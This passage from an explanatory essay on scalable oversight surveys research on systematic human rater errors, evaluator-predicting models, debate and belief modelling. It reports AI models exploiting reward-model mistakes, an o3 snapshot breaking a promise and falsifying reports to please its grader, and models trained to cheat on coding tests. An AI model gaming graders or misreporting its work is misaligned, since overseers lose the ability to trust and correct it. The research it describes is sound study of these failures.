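The measurements fit that prediction well. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, about 23-fold. The relative signal strength fell from 1/11 to 1/51. In the bounds by Zhu and colleagues, the data needed grows with the inverse square of that strength, which implies an increase of about 21.5-fold.

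Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by what happens within a batch of training examples. Random labels push the network in many different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push the same way and add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, which fits their explanation. But if raters make the same mistake on every example of some kind, the wrong labels also push the same way, as with the landed aircraft that were all labeled as cars.

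### What the reply still establishes

The MNIST result refutes the crude argument that a model trained on many wrong ratings must turn out badly. If raters' mistakes on each kind of answer are scattered and the right verdict is the most common one, a model can become much more reliable than its raters. The result doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because the experiment excluded the kind of error he describes.

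The students' success in Burns and colleagues' experiments is better evidence for the optimistic side, because a weak model's errors depend on the input. But those students readily copied errors that followed a simple pattern, as "compactly describable" errors do. Much therefore depends on how easily the model in training can learn the pattern in human errors. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to predict than a small model's errors are.

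### From learning ratings to maximising them

A classifier that copies a few human mistakes is wrong on a few inputs, but a system that searches for the highest-rated answer can do much worse, because it may tend to select answers that people mistakenly rate too highly.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless, but raters mistake the flaw for a strength and rate the answer above every sound one. They rate all the others correctly, so only 0.1% of ratings are wrong. The table shows how often a system that picks the highest-rated answer chooses a flawed one.

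| Number of answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The result depends on the type of error. If raters had only added a little random noise to every rating, choosing from more answers would usually still have produced a better one.

Developers can limit the pressure by penalising the assistant for moving far from how it behaved before training on the ratings. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues weakened this penalty in steps for a model that wrote summaries. The predicted ratings kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. A moderate penalty therefore worked well. But the summary model was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which the team discovered by asking people to judge the summaries. If people had made the same mistakes, their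 ratings would not have fallen.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper concerns AI agents that do safety research, whose conclusions people would have to check. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80, and training on their feedback removes 90% of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others. That leaves 8 noticeable mistakes and 20 hidden ones. The agent makes far fewer mistakes than before, but reviewers now catch only 29% of them instead of 80%. If reviewers assume they still catch most mistakes, they will trust the agent too much.

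Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it. They cite cases where current models cheat on tests or misreport their work, but acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. In most fields, later experiments would also expose some hidden mistakes. They think this safeguard is weaker for AI safety, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

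### Predicting the evaluator

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related way that training could go wrong. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The developers want the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" It could learn to answer from its own information about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the camera would conclude.

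The two strategies give the same answers as long as the camera is reliable. They differ if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A system that predicts the evaluator's answer would then say "yes" even if it had detected the theft.

Ordinary training doesn't favour telling the truth over predicting the evaluators' answers, and it may favour predicting them. Suppose evaluators are right about 98% of 10,000 training questions. A system that always tells the truth disagrees with 200 labels, while one that perfectly predicts the evaluators disagrees with none. Removing the 200 wrong labels would make the two strategies fit the training data equally well, but it wouldn't determine which one the system uses on harder questions.

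Which strategy a network learns therefore depends on which is easier to learn. If a model already represents whether the diamond is there, reporting this might be easier to learn than predicting what a person would believe. But people's conclusions may be simple to predict, as the supervisor's labels were when Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's opinion in every question. A model that predicts the evaluator's conclusions may still represent the truth internally, like many of the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to give wrong answers in some contexts.

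### How evaluators err

Both sides of the dispute need to know what human errors look like, but there is little evidence from people who supervise AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the judgements of these supervisors as strikingly under-examined. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, disagreements about values, and limits on attention, counterfactual reasoning and expertise.

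Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people can check a model's answers on subjects they don't know. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. For each question, a participant:

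1. Gave a probability for each answer.
2. Read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always.
3. Gave a revised probability.
4. Researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.
5. Gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. They often took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research was of some use. But final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, and a participant who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

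The suggestions may have failed partly because they were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of the subjects. Twenty minutes of reading about evidence law might make anyone more confident in a plausible wrong answer. The participants were not experts, and the team tested only simple kinds of help. Whatever the cause, if these judgements became training labels, many of the errors would be on answers that a model had got wrong and explained convincingly.

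The team also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, will score 85% without finding a flaw in the model's reasoning. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

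### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that models learn to please whoever or whatever scores them. The paper studies graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs during training. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards.

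A well-behaved model and a reward-seeking one act alike when the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore gave models false beliefs under which the two conflict:

1. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
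3. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If G_f means that the grader prefers behaviour f and D_f means that the other party does, the measure is

gap = rate of f under (G_f, D_not-f) − rate of f under (G_not-f, D_f).

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour matches the grader's preferences more than the opposing party's. The team taught the model these preferences through fine-tuning because a model might treat claims about them in a prompt as false or as a test. The opposing party is needed because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users want the same thing.

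They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
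| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. It also appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew during training, while preferences among those parties changed much less. The growth was clear in some sets and uncertain in others.

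The team tested the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version. For the other model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

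*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, gives an example from a late snapshot of the model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

These results make the concern about predicting the evaluator more plausible, because they show a model distinguishing what the grader rewards from what its developers want, and often following the grader. They don't show a model learning human mistakes. The graders were automated, the beliefs were artificial, and the growth over time comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues relied mostly on short programming tasks, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning on the documents might have changed the models in other ways.

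### Modelling what evaluators believe

If developers knew what evaluators had misunderstood, they could interpret the ratings correctly. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

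In this theory, an evaluator cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour and gives each one a value. The rating is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The behaviour's true worth is the same sum, calculated from the features it actually has.

One of their examples is about computer code. The table shows what an evaluator sees in five pieces of code. The ratings assume the evaluator values a security vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

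| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 (missed one) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a developer has only the ratings for B to E. These determine the values of the last three features, but the evaluator noticed no vulnerability in any of the four, so the ratings give no information about what a vulnerability is worth. Even a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit them. With A's rating, the developer can work out the value. Validity is worth 3 and A is rated −2, so a vulnerability must be worth −5.

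This works only if the developer knows that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in E. A learner that assumes evaluators see everything would treat A and E as identical code with ratings of −2 and 3. The best compromise is a rating of 0.5, which puts the value of a vulnerability at −2.5. If evaluators missed nine vulnerabilities for every one they caught, the estimate would be −0.5, a tenth of the true value.

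More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true worth of every behaviour if each behaviour's actual features can be written as a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator perceived in the rated examples. Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for missing ratings. In an example about children's stories, it is enough to know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

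Nobody has an exact list of what evaluators care about and believe, so the paper also considers approximate models. An approximate model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. But a broader model may leave more possibilities open. The paper suggests building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but it reports no experiments. It also assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical ratings and covers choices between answers only in a special case.

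### Separating values from mistakes

The evaluator who gave E a rating of 3 may have missed the vulnerability, or may have seen it and not cared. If there are no other ratings, both explanations fit equally well. It is similarly hard to distinguish between a harsh labeller, a lenient one and an ambiguous CV.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even if we knew what someone would do in every situation, we could not work out their values without assumptions about how they make decisions. The same behaviour could come from a person who pursues their values competently, from one who has the opposite values and always chooses the worst option by their own standards, or from one who has no values and acts from habit.

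Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not enough to identify their values, because reversing both the values and the way the person pursues them gives an almost equally simple explanation of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator's beliefs are known, or at least that the approximate model covers them. They point out that some model can always reproduce the ratings. For example, its only feature could be "goodness", and it could treat the rating as the evaluator's belief about how good something is. But a developer would need to know the true worth of every behaviour to specify this model, so it would be useless.

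Developers can get more evidence by pointing out the vulnerability in E to the evaluator. If the evaluator then lowers the rating, the first rating was probably a mistake. This assumes that people's judgements are closer to their values after an explanation, which seems reasonable for a security flaw. The assumption is less safe when the explanation comes from an AI system that is good at persuasion.

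### Debate that tolerates some errors

Another approach is to assume that some human answers are wrong and try to limit their influence. In debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. Each can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so ideally the judge needs to decide only a few small questions. If the judge is systematically wrong about some of these, a false claim can win.

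In 2025, researchers proposed a version of debate for judges who are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of the total and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under every such set of replacements.

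With ε at 1%, an argument that depends on a single human judgement about a rare question will fail, since Bob can replace that answer. Alice needs enough separate support that Bob can't undermine all of it by replacing 1% of the answers. This makes the method cautious, but it may also lead it to reject many true claims. If all the questions relevant to a narrow technical subject make up less than 1% of the total, Bob could replace every answer that matters.

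Because a set of questions may be too large to write down, the researchers suggest keeping a frozen copy of Bob and asking it, for each question that comes up, whether to replace the answer. Testing it on a random sample of questions would show whether it replaces answers too often. But the frozen copy would have to work out a good strategy before seeing how the debate develops, which could be very hard. It is also unclear what the method guarantees when the debaters have limited ability.

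A more basic difficulty is that "a share ε of all questions" could mean a share of the questions people normally answer or of those that come up in debates. Suppose people are wrong on 0.1% of ordinary questions. If trained debaters ask those questions 500 times as often as they normally occur, the judge will be wrong on half of the questions in the debate. Skilled debaters have a reason to look for such questions, just as searching for highly rated answers tends to turn up the ones that raters misjudge.

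Developers could avoid this mismatch by measuring ε on the questions from actual debates, which they can observe. They would still have to find out how often people answer those questions incorrectly, and the questions would change as the debaters improved.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a further problem for debates about whether an AI system is safe. Deciding this would mean combining many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same assumptions. Even if people judged each piece correctly, they would be far too confident if they treated ten studies that rely on one doubtful assumption as independent. Existing forms of debate have no good way to handle this.

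There is also no obvious way to choose ε, because for many of the questions nobody has correct answers to compare with the human ones. Spending more time and expertise on a sample of the questions would give a partial check. Another suggestion is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful results, then lower it slightly. That would make the method as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but people might still be wrong more often than the method can tolerate.
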